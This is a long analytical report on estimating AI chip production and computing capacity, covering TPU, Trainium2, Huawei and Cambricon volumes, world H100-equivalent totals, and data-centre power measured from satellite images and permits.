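Some TPUs no longer go to Google. In December 2025, Tan named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order for TPUs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, which reproduces an analysis by SemiAnalysis, puts this order at about 400,000 v7 chips. The price per chip is therefore about $25,000, twice the modelled price of $12,000, probably because Anthropic is buying complete systems, including networking and other equipment. An analyst who divided the $10 billion by the modelled price would count more than 800,000 chips. Nvidia's server sales cause the same problem, but its server prices are much closer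 to its chip prices.

### Amazon's Trainium2: an estimate that was too high

Amazon's disclosure of its Trainium2 volume provides a check on an outside estimate. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and wrote in its data table that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI's estimate had been about 1.8 times that number, and it cut the estimate to 1.4 million in March.

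Epoch AI had started from two data-centre sites that Amazon built for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, it estimated that they held about 714,000 Trainium2 chips in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 in Madison, Mississippi, at the end of 2025. To get from these sites to all Trainium2 chips, it needed two more numbers:

total = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips.

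Epoch AI puts the sites' share at 70–85%, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of how many chips Anthropic used before the sites opened. It puts Anthropic's share at 60–90%, which it calls a "rough guess". The highest shares give a total of 1.35 million chips, and the lowest give 2.46 million. Epoch AI's current published calculation has a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval of 1.3–2.7 million.

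Amazon's figure implies that the two sites held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, close to the highest share these assumptions allow. Epoch AI's count for the sites may therefore have been roughly right. The larger error probably came from greatly overestimating the number of chips elsewhere, which it could not see. Its first estimate was also near the top of the range the evidence supported, and its stated confidence that the total exceeded 2 million implied that a total as low as Amazon's was unlikely.

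Some evidence had suggested a lower number. In February 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging schedule to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI now estimates for 2024 gives 1.4 million. But the forecast was nearly a year old when Epoch AI published its estimate, and one good forecast doesn't show that the method is reliable.

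Amazon's statement is also ambiguous. The company said "over 1.4 million" on its earnings call, "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the number seems to describe early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI suggests an error of about 10% for these reasons, which is far too small to explain a gap of 1.1 million chips.

The correction removed about 740,000 H100e from the world total, or roughly 4% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold by the end of 2025. It cut Amazon's total by almost half. Estimates for Amazon's other chips are still weak. Epoch AI leaves out Trainium3, which became widely available in December 2025, and its estimate for the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips of 2024 ranges from 200,000 to 1 million. Each of these older chips has about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power, so even 1 million of them would make up just a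 fifth of Amazon's total.

### Wafers, packaging and memory as upper limits

The supply of advanced wafers, packaging and HBM limits how many AI chips all designers together can sell. TSMC's packaging technology, called CoWoS, mounts the die and the memory on a shared base that is itself cut from a wafer. Epoch AI converts chip counts into the components they require:

- logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × share of working dies × share of successful packages)
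- packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of successful packages)
- HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ share of successful packages

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips can be made. Epoch AI estimates that the world's HBM output in the fourth quarter of 2025 was worth $11.2 billion. An Nvidia B300 contains 288 gigabytes of HBM, which cost about $4,300 at $15 per gigabyte. By this rough calculation, the quarter's entire output would have been enough for about 2.6 million B300s.

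The scarcest component changes over time. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98–99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity around the end of 2024, but only 83–86% from the second quarter of 2025, after TSMC had expanded it. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Logic wafers were never close to a limit, because the four companies used only about 10% of the supply of advanced wafers in 2025. Apple alone probably used more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than all four did for their AI chips.

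This check can catch a count that is impossibly high, but it misses many smaller errors. Epoch AI first estimated 2.0 million Trainium2 chips for 2025, then corrected the figure to 1.1 million. The corrected figure corresponds to about 6% of the world's HBM that year, and the original to about 11%. The original would have raised the four companies' combined share from 90% to 95%, which is still possible, so the annual HBM total would not have revealed the mistake.

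Supply figures also contain errors. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. Timing also matters because a chip uses packaging capacity and memory about eight weeks before its sale, and its logic die is finished about ten weeks before. Epoch AI calculates the four companies' consumption from its own sales estimates, adjusted for unsold stock, so a low share for one company may only mean that Epoch AI has counted too few of its chips.

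Other analysts' estimates provide only a partial check on Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated that Broadcom used 96,000 packaging wafers in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 81,000 for TPUs. The gap is wider for 2024, at 70,000 compared with 51,000. JP Morgan's figures may include chips that Broadcom makes for Meta and others. If all the wafers were for TPUs, Epoch AI's estimates would be substantially too low. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so people outside the bank can't determine which explanation is correct.

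The HBM that Epoch AI cannot assign to the four companies made up 36% of the market, or about $2.65 billion, in the fourth quarter of 2024. Chinese companies were then buying as much HBM as they could before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December alone, worth $1.3–1.7 billion at the prices Epoch AI assumes. Much of this memory went into Huawei's chips.

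### Huawei: counts that differ by a factor of four

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 Ascend chips. The company made two main models that year, the 910B and the newer 910C, which combines two dies in one package. Epoch AI compared the counts below. Bernstein is a research and brokerage firm.

| Source of the 2025 count | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
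| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 | – |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

The Epoch AI row only combines such counts. For the 910C, Epoch AI preferred SemiAnalysis's number because SemiAnalysis had published far more detail than the others. The estimates for 2024 also disagree. The Financial Times reported 200,000 910Bs, while the Chinese news site 36kr, SemiAnalysis and Bernstein gave 400,000–450,000. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), published in Epoch AI's newsletter in July 2025, still used 200,000 for 2024 and a reported target of 400,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's published figure for 2025 therefore doubled within about half a year.

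**Domestic and foreign dies.** The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. They say Huawei relied on this stockpile through 2024 and 2025. They also think 200,000 is far too low because a single-digit percentage of the advanced capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would soon be enough for more than a million dies. This argument is about what SMIC could make, and a manufacturer with poor yields and other customers may make much less.

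*Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, from Gulf News, reports that Bloomberg's sources expected up to 1 million dies in 2025. If 600,000 of them went into 300,000 910Cs, up to 400,000 were left for 910Bs, which need one die each. That would make a total of up to 700,000 chips, the same as Bernstein's. SemiAnalysis's counts require almost 1.5 million dies, so the difference between Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis doesn't come from confusing dies with chips.

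Huawei planned to sell 200,000 of the 300,000 910Cs that Bloomberg reported and keep about 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects. A count of sales to outside customers would leave out this third. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, which retells the Bloomberg report, adds that the die figures include dies already in stock and allow for expected production failures. Bloomberg's report came out before the end of 2025, so it describes what Huawei planned for the year rather than what it achieved.

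The high count of about 800,000 chips is consistent with estimates of Huawei's HBM supply, though these don't show that Huawei made that many. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from late 2024 to the end of 2025. If one package in five failed, this production took 7.6 million stacks and left 2.8 million for 2026.

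Huawei's revenue fits the high count of 800,000 chips less well. It earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). Epoch AI assumes prices of $15,000 for a 910B and $20,000 for a 910C in its data table. At those prices, 800,000 chips would have brought in $15 billion, twice the reported amount. Dividing the reported revenue by 800,000 gives only about $9,400 per chip. Cambricon earned almost as much for a chip with a third of the 910C's computing power.

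This gap has several possible explanations. Huawei may give large discounts, its revenue may exclude chips for its own cloud, and some chips made in 2025 may have reached customers only in 2026. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI may also count too many chips. With Epoch AI's prices and chip mix, the reported revenue corresponds to 400,000 chips. The prices are rough assumptions, so this doesn't refute the higher count of 800,000, but it makes that count less certain.

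### Huawei's production in 2026

For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend chips with a combined 880,000 H100e. It adds up what each source of memory would allow:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | cheaper, slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | remaining foreign stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
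| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues had been much more pessimistic in September 2025. They expected Huawei's foreign HBM to run out by the end of that year and Chinese-made HBM to suffice for only 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026. The two analyses almost agree about Chinese-made HBM and differ mainly because the foreign stockpile lasted longer and because the 950PR doesn't use HBM. Patel and colleagues had mentioned slower memory as an option but considered it unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. A production limit based on HBM supply therefore holds only as long as the designer keeps using HBM. Avoiding HBM makes for a slower chip, and the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Like the 950DT, it also has about half an H100's computing power with 8-bit numbers.

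The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026, which Epoch AI notes is close to its own total. The two figures are probably not independent. Half of Epoch AI's total is the 750,000 950PRs, a production target that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* also reports, and both numbers may come from Huawei's own planning. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative". It assumes that the excess revenue of two Samsung memory distributors with unusually high sales came from smuggled HBM, and converts that excess to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte.

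Such targets can quickly become outdated. In 2025, Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies in total, The Japan Times reported. Epoch AI now expects fewer 910Cs and a much larger number of 950-series chips, which also contain two compute dies each. It estimates that Huawei needs about 3 million compute dies for 2026, nearly twice the planned number, although the newer dies are considerably smaller.

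### Cambricon: known units, uncertain performance

Cambricon produced 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436, according to its annual report. These totals cover all its products, including small chips for devices outside data centres, so Epoch AI has to separate out the company's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590.

The report also gives growth rates, which Epoch AI uses to calculate the 2024 figures. Production grew by 410% and sales by 202%, so Cambricon made about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 38,900. Other sources put 2024 sales of the Siyuan 590 at 25,000–26,000, so Epoch AI treats all the units produced that year as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,900 units sold as small chips. The small chips brought in 6.54 million yuan that year, or about 470 yuan each. At the same price, their 2025 revenue of 3.39 million yuan corresponds to about 7,200 chips. Subtracting these from total 2025 sales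 leaves 110,000 Siyuan 590s.

The split for 2024 assumes that all the small chips came from older stock, which Epoch AI cannot confirm, but the purchases of Cambricon's largest customer support the result. That customer, widely believed to be ByteDance, accounted for 79% of Cambricon's 2024 revenue, and independent reports put ByteDance's purchases at about 20,000 chips, or 80% of the estimated total. The split has little effect on the Siyuan 590 count for 2025, which would be only 7% lower if the small chips had cost half as much and there had therefore been twice as many.

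Dividing Cambricon's data-centre revenue by the number of Siyuan 590s gives an average price of about $6,400 per chip in 2024 and $8,500 in 2025. The 2025 average, about 58,800 yuan, is just below the market prices of 60,000–80,000 yuan that the Chinese press reported in September 2025. The average may have risen because ByteDance received a large early discount and because demand grew after the US restricted the H20.

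The number of chips Cambricon sold in 2025 is known to within a few percent, but estimates of each chip's performance differ by about a third. Epoch AI uses a reported 512 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which makes one Siyuan 590 worth 0.26 H100e. A slide attributed to a Cambricon co-founder gives 345 trillion with 16-bit numbers, which would be 0.35 H100e measured against the H100's 16-bit rate. The 110,000 chips sold in 2025 therefore add up to between 29,000 and 38,000 H100e.

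Bloomberg reports that Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor. The Siyuan 590 also uses HBM, so Cambricon competes with Huawei for the limited Chinese supply, and the target is weak evidence of how many chips Cambricon will make.

### How far to trust market-research counts

Market-research firms charge for much of the detail that an outsider would need to check their numbers. Counterpoint Research's *AI ASICs Shipment Forecast, Dec 2025* (2025) is a workbook with unit forecasts for custom chips from 2024 to 2027 by customer, design partner and manufacturing process. Its free description mentions a "significant volume revision" for 2026 without giving the size. The firm's public summary, *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026), gives mainly growth multiples and market shares. It forecasts that shipments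 of servers with custom chips will triple between 2024 and 2027 and that Broadcom will have a 60% share as design partner, but it doesn't give the number of chips.

TrendForce's *Google Led TPU Innovation with Patent Spike* forecasts that TPU shipments will grow by more than 40% in 2026, but it doesn't give a starting number, so the forecast is nearly impossible to test. Growth of more than 40% from the 2.7 million TPUs calculated above for 2025 would mean at least 3.8 million in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for the first three quarters of 2026 add up to only about 1.7 million, so Google would need more than 2 million in the last quarter. TrendForce may have started from a lower number, included TPUs that Google develops with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, or been too optimistic. The published forecast doesn't include enough detail to determine which of these explains the gap.

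A published unit count can be ambiguous. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024. If 300,000 were Trainium2s, about 1 million must have been older models, but a SemiAnalysis chart suggests there were only about 200,000 older chips. Omdia may have assumed far more Trainium2s, but Epoch AI could not find out how Omdia had divided its total by model.

SemiAnalysis publishes more of its reasoning than most analysts, as its Huawei analysis shows, but it too sells its full model. In an article on the TPU, SemiAnalysis writes that it told clients in early August 2025 about much larger TPU orders for 2026, and in early September that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs. Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal in October. This record is good evidence that the firm has well-informed contacts among suppliers, but weaker evidence that its unit counts are accurate,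 because firms advertise the predictions that succeeded.

Analysts' counts have a mixed record in the few cases where outsiders can compare them with company figures. IDC's estimate for Cambricon in 2024 agrees with the production figure derived from the company's annual report, and Morgan Stanley's forecast for Trainium2 was close to what Amazon later disclosed. Huawei has no such figure, and the counts of its chips differ by a factor of four. Agreement between firms is hard to interpret because they may speak to the same suppliers or read each other's reports. Epoch AI's large error on Trainium2 is known in detail because it published its estimate, assumptions and a dated correction. A firm that revises a private workbook may make equally large errors that only its clients would notice.

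## World totals and data-centre records: how much computing power exists and who uses it

By the end of 2025, AI chip makers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This figure is the sum of estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so errors in any of them affect the total. As a second approach, Epoch AI estimates how many chips companies' existing data centres can hold.

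### Successive totals

Epoch AI put the world total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, about 20 million in May and 20.2 million in June. None of these totals includes chips sold in 2026, so the increase does not reflect purchases during those five months. The January data stopped in the autumn of 2025, at the end of Nvidia's and Broadcom's latest financial quarters, and later versions added the remaining weeks of 2025. Epoch AI also raised its estimate for Google's TPUs and cut the one for Amazon's Trainium2.

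The entries in Epoch AI's table of late January 2026 add up as follows:

| Period | H100e sold | Makers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million | Nvidia, and Google from the fourth quarter |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | Nvidia, Google |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | all five |
| January–September 2025 | 9.7 million | all five |
| October–December 2025 (incomplete) | 1.5 million | all except AMD |

The total is 18.1 million H100e, and more than half of it was sold in 2025, so the gaps in the early years have little effect on it. If AMD, Amazon and Huawei had added a quarter to all sales up to the end of 2023, the total for the end of 2025 would be only 2% higher. Smaller designers currently have even less effect. Cambricon's 2025 sales, at most 38,000 H100e, would add about 0.2%.

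The total includes delivered chips that are not yet running and chips that owners have retired, so it is closer to the amount sold since 2022 than to the amount in use.

### Two growth rates

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for the computing power sold per quarter. The older one, fitted to data since 2022, is 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every 7 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported growth of 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every 9 months.

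The surge of 2023 accounts for most of the difference. Nvidia began to ship the H100 in large numbers that year, and quarterly sales rose from 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, almost six times as much. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 they rose from 0.92 million to 3.9 million, or 2.6-fold a year. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth average out at

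(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

per year. The older rate thus mixes one exceptional year with slower ones. Its interval doesn't reach down to 2.5 because the fit assumes that a single rate held throughout, so the interval says nothing about a change of pace.

The older rate is also slightly inflated because the data for some companies start later. Data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in the first quarter of 2024, so part of that quarter's increase comes from counting more companies. Epoch AI writes that these makers accounted for less than 10% of production at the time and that the effect is probably minimal, but in its January table they supply 25% of that quarter's computing power. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, sales by all makers in the data grew 3.1-fold a year, while sales by Nvidia and Google alone grew 2.8-fold.

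Growth has clearly slowed since 2023, but nobody has established a further slowdown since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of one, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The data ended before Nvidia booked any revenue from Rubin, which then brought in nearly $20 billion in a single quarter.

Spending offers a rough comparison. In *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, an analysis for the research firm BloombergNEF, Arnold (2026) expects the 14 largest listed data-centre operators to invest close to $750 billion in 2026, about 1.7 times as much as in 2025. If chips also deliver 30% more computing power per dollar each year, which is Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the two factors multiply to about 2.2. That is somewhat below 2.5, but the investment also pays for land and buildings, and other companies buy chips too.

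Companies sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales then grew at the newer rate of 26% a quarter, or 2.5-fold a year, companies sold about 19 million more over the next three quarters, and the stock reached roughly 40 million by the end of September 2026. In November, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If this refers to the stock, which was about 16 million in September 2025, the stock a year later was about 42 million. Both calculations use the same sales data, so their agreement does not independently confirm the total.

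### Measuring data centres from above

Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. In the images, cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Images taken over several months show when builders clear the land, close the roofs and install the cooling. Permits provide some of the missing information. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often lists their number and capacity.

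The cooling equipment matters most, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's capacity to visible features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for these towers. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

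Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, its model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same cases, so errors at new sites are probably larger. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which can each house tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious fans. Where possible, Epoch AI therefore combines several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six, including the substations, gas turbines and cooling units. The resulting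 estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

### From megawatts to chips

To convert the Abilene figure into computing power, suppose that a 147-megawatt building holds only Nvidia B200s, rated at 1,200 watts each. By the rule that a site draws about twice the rated power of its chips, 73.5 megawatts are left for the chips. That is enough for about 61,000 B200s, or 155,000 H100e at 2.53 H100e per chip.

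Epoch AI's full method splits the factor of two into separate parts. Cooling and other building systems raise the peak power of a site to 1.2 times its IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon, and to 1.4 times elsewhere. Processors, memory, network equipment and other parts add a further factor of 1.74 for Nvidia's current racks. The calculation for the same building becomes

147 MW ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.74 ÷ 1,200 W ≈ 50,000 chips,

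or 127,000 H100e. The rule of thumb is almost exact for Google and Amazon, where the factors multiply to 2.1. At other sites they multiply to 2.4, and the rule gives about a fifth too many chips.

Uncertainty about the type of chip is another source of error. If the building held H100s instead, the same electrical power would supply about 86,000 of them, which would provide a third less computing power. Companies rarely say which chips a site contains. Epoch AI usually infers the type from its estimates of who bought which chips, and assumes that a chip comes into use one quarter after its sale.

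These sites use only 60–80% of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, because some equipment is idle or under maintenance. Estimating the number of chips from a site's average electricity use would therefore give too low a count.

### How far the sites check the world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the first version of the data-centre database, which covered 13 US sites with about 2.5 million H100e in late 2025. At the end of March 2026, the tracked sites had 5.2 million H100e in operation, equal to 26% of the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The share had reached 46% by 3 December 2026, though Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

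The interval is too wide for the sites to confirm the world total, but they do suggest a minimum. The 99 sites now in the database have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. If they all matched the ratio at the five largest, about 1,100 H100e per megawatt, they would contain 17 million H100e, and a lower world total would be very hard to justify. If those 17 million are 46% of all running chips, the world has about 37 million H100e in operation, close to the 40 million calculated from sales.

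This agreement is again weaker than it looks. The power estimates don't depend on chip sales, but the guesses about chip types do, and Epoch AI calculates the 46% by dividing by its own sales total. The sites it has not found are the main obstacle to an independent count. Many of them draw less than 100 megawatts, and the database still mostly covers the United States.

### The largest sites

In late November 2026, SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. The table combines Epoch AI's ranking with its list of each site's users.

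| Site | Owner | Main users | IT power | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million H100e |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.02 million H100e |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million H100e |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 million H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 0.77 million H100e |

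Data centres rank differently by power capacity than by computing power. New Carlisle has a quarter more power capacity than Abilene but a fifth less computing power, because its Trainium2 chips do fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. New Carlisle ranked first by power capacity at the beginning of the month in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), when Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts. Colossus 2 grew by almost a third within a few weeks.

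The record for computing power at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every 7 months. Epoch AI fitted this rate to ten record-holders, from a Google site with 80,000 H100e to Prometheus with 760,000 in May 2026. The rate is imprecise because it is based on only ten sites, whose sizes and dates are uncertain. When Epoch AI varied these at random in 1,000 simulations, 90% of the fitted rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Still, extending the trend line to late November 2026 gives about 1.4 million H100e, very close to the current size of Colossus 2.

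The record for electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every 10 months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more computing per watt. The older study *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found a similar pattern over a longer period. From 2019 to 2025, the computing power of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, while their electrical power needs doubled each year. More chips and faster chips contributed equally to the growth in computing power (on a logarithmic scale).

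Companies' building plans are less reliable than measurements of existing data centres. In June, Epoch AI projected that Abilene would reach 1 million H100e at the beginning of November and Prometheus at the beginning of October. Abilene reached that level about on time, but Prometheus was still at 770,000 in late November. Epoch AI expected the record to pass from Colossus 2 to a site called Goodnight in October 2027, with about 2 million H100e, and then to one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027, with about 3.5 million. The owner of a record site may split it among several users and tasks, so the site does not necessarily host a record training run.

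### Sold, running and retired chips

Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 12 to 16 million were running then. Epoch AI gets the higher figure by assuming that chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and the lower figure by assuming two quarters.

There is little evidence on the delay between the sale of a chip and its installation. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, put its installation time at about three months in May 2025 and at a matter of weeks by the end of the year. But CoreWeave counts from delivery, and Nvidia may book the revenue earlier, when it sells the chips to a server manufacturer, so the total delay can be longer than these figures suggest. CoreWeave may also be faster than the average buyer.

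Chips leave service because they fail or because their owner needs the electricity for more efficient ones. The failure records that Epoch AI has used imply average lives of three to nine years. Based on data-sheet figures, a B300 does about 2.3 times as many operations per watt as an A100, so an owner who is short of power gains a lot by replacing old chips. But high demand makes old chips worth keeping wherever there is space and power for them, and Epoch AI reports that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI calls the lifetime of AI hardware controversial and thinks many chips from 2023 and earlier are probably still in use.

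The dispute has little effect on the world total so far. If owners had scrapped every chip sold before 2024, the stock at the end of 2025 would have been 1.6 million H100e (8%) smaller. By the end of 2026, those chips made up less than 4% of everything sold.

That would change if growth stopped. With constant sales, the working stock settles at

annual sales × average lifetime,

so a lifetime of three years instead of six would cut it in half. An analyst who kept adding up sales without subtracting old chips would then overstate the stock more each year.

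### Owners and users

Five cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total (5 million H100e), Meta about a tenth, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle roughly a third combined. These are shares of ownership rather than use, and they come from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), which divides the sales estimates among owners using company disclosures and analysts' figures.

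The leading AI developers look quite different in the two counts, because most of them either rent their chips or, like Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI laboratory), share a parent company's fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of computing power in use at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
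|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The width of each interval depends on the kind of evidence behind it. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because it disclosed the chips in its two main data centres. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its electrical capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chips by assuming a mix of Nvidia models for each year. Electrical capacity rose 9.5-fold in two years, while computing power rose about 17-fold because newer chips do more computing per watt. Reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing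 in 2025 lead to a broadly similar estimate.

The evidence for Anthropic's figure is weaker. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, nearly three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, in which case its annual spending would understate its capacity in December. The Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle alone contributed about 500,000 H100e.

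Google DeepMind's computing power is hard to estimate because it shares Google's chips with other users. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs Google's own Gemini models for companies. The other half supplies both DeepMind and older uses such as recommendation systems. If 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, the median estimate for DeepMind is about 40% of them, and the interval runs from a quarter to nearly two thirds. It is therefore unclear from the data whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more computing power. Meta's chips are hard to divide for a similar reason, since outside estimates from mid-2025 assigned about half of them to the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

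The estimates also depend on what counts as use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* excludes from OpenAI's total the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, because OpenAI neither pays for nor controls them. Including such cases would raise the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10–25%.

The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running AI chips if chips start operating one quarter after sale, and 51% if they take two quarters. In May 2026, before it had these estimates, Epoch AI judged that the five developers probably used less than half. Whether that is right depends on the installation time, which nobody has measured for the industry as a whole. The remaining chips serve smaller developers, openly available models, and other kinds of AI such as recommendation systems, image generation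 and biology.

The ranking at the end of 2025 is already out of date. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site with about 300,000 H100e, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equals about half of the table's estimate for SpaceXAI and a quarter of its estimate for Anthropic. By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure. That is close to $40 billion a year, not far below the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in all of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes Anthropic's spending as growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic may be paying a large premium for the Colossus chips, so its gap with OpenAI could be wider in computing power than in spending.

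## Data sheets: performance and energy efficiency across chip generations

Every estimate in H100-equivalents relies on peak rates from data sheets. Researchers also use these rates to measure how fast chips improve, mainly with Epoch AI's database of more than 180 chips, last updated on 19 November 2026. The measured improvement depends heavily on the number format. Between 2016 and 2026, Nvidia's leading chip became 12 times faster at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but more than 800 times faster if each chip uses its fastest format with at least 8 bits.

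### From data sheets to a trend line

Epoch AI starts with the chips that developers used to train the models in its database of notable AI models. It then adds chips whose description, number formats or chip family make it clear that they were made for machine learning, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. Versions of a chip with different specifications, such as the two main forms of the H100, get separate entries. The release date is the day customers could first buy, rent or use the chip, not counting pre-orders. If a data sheet lacks a figure, the field stays empty.

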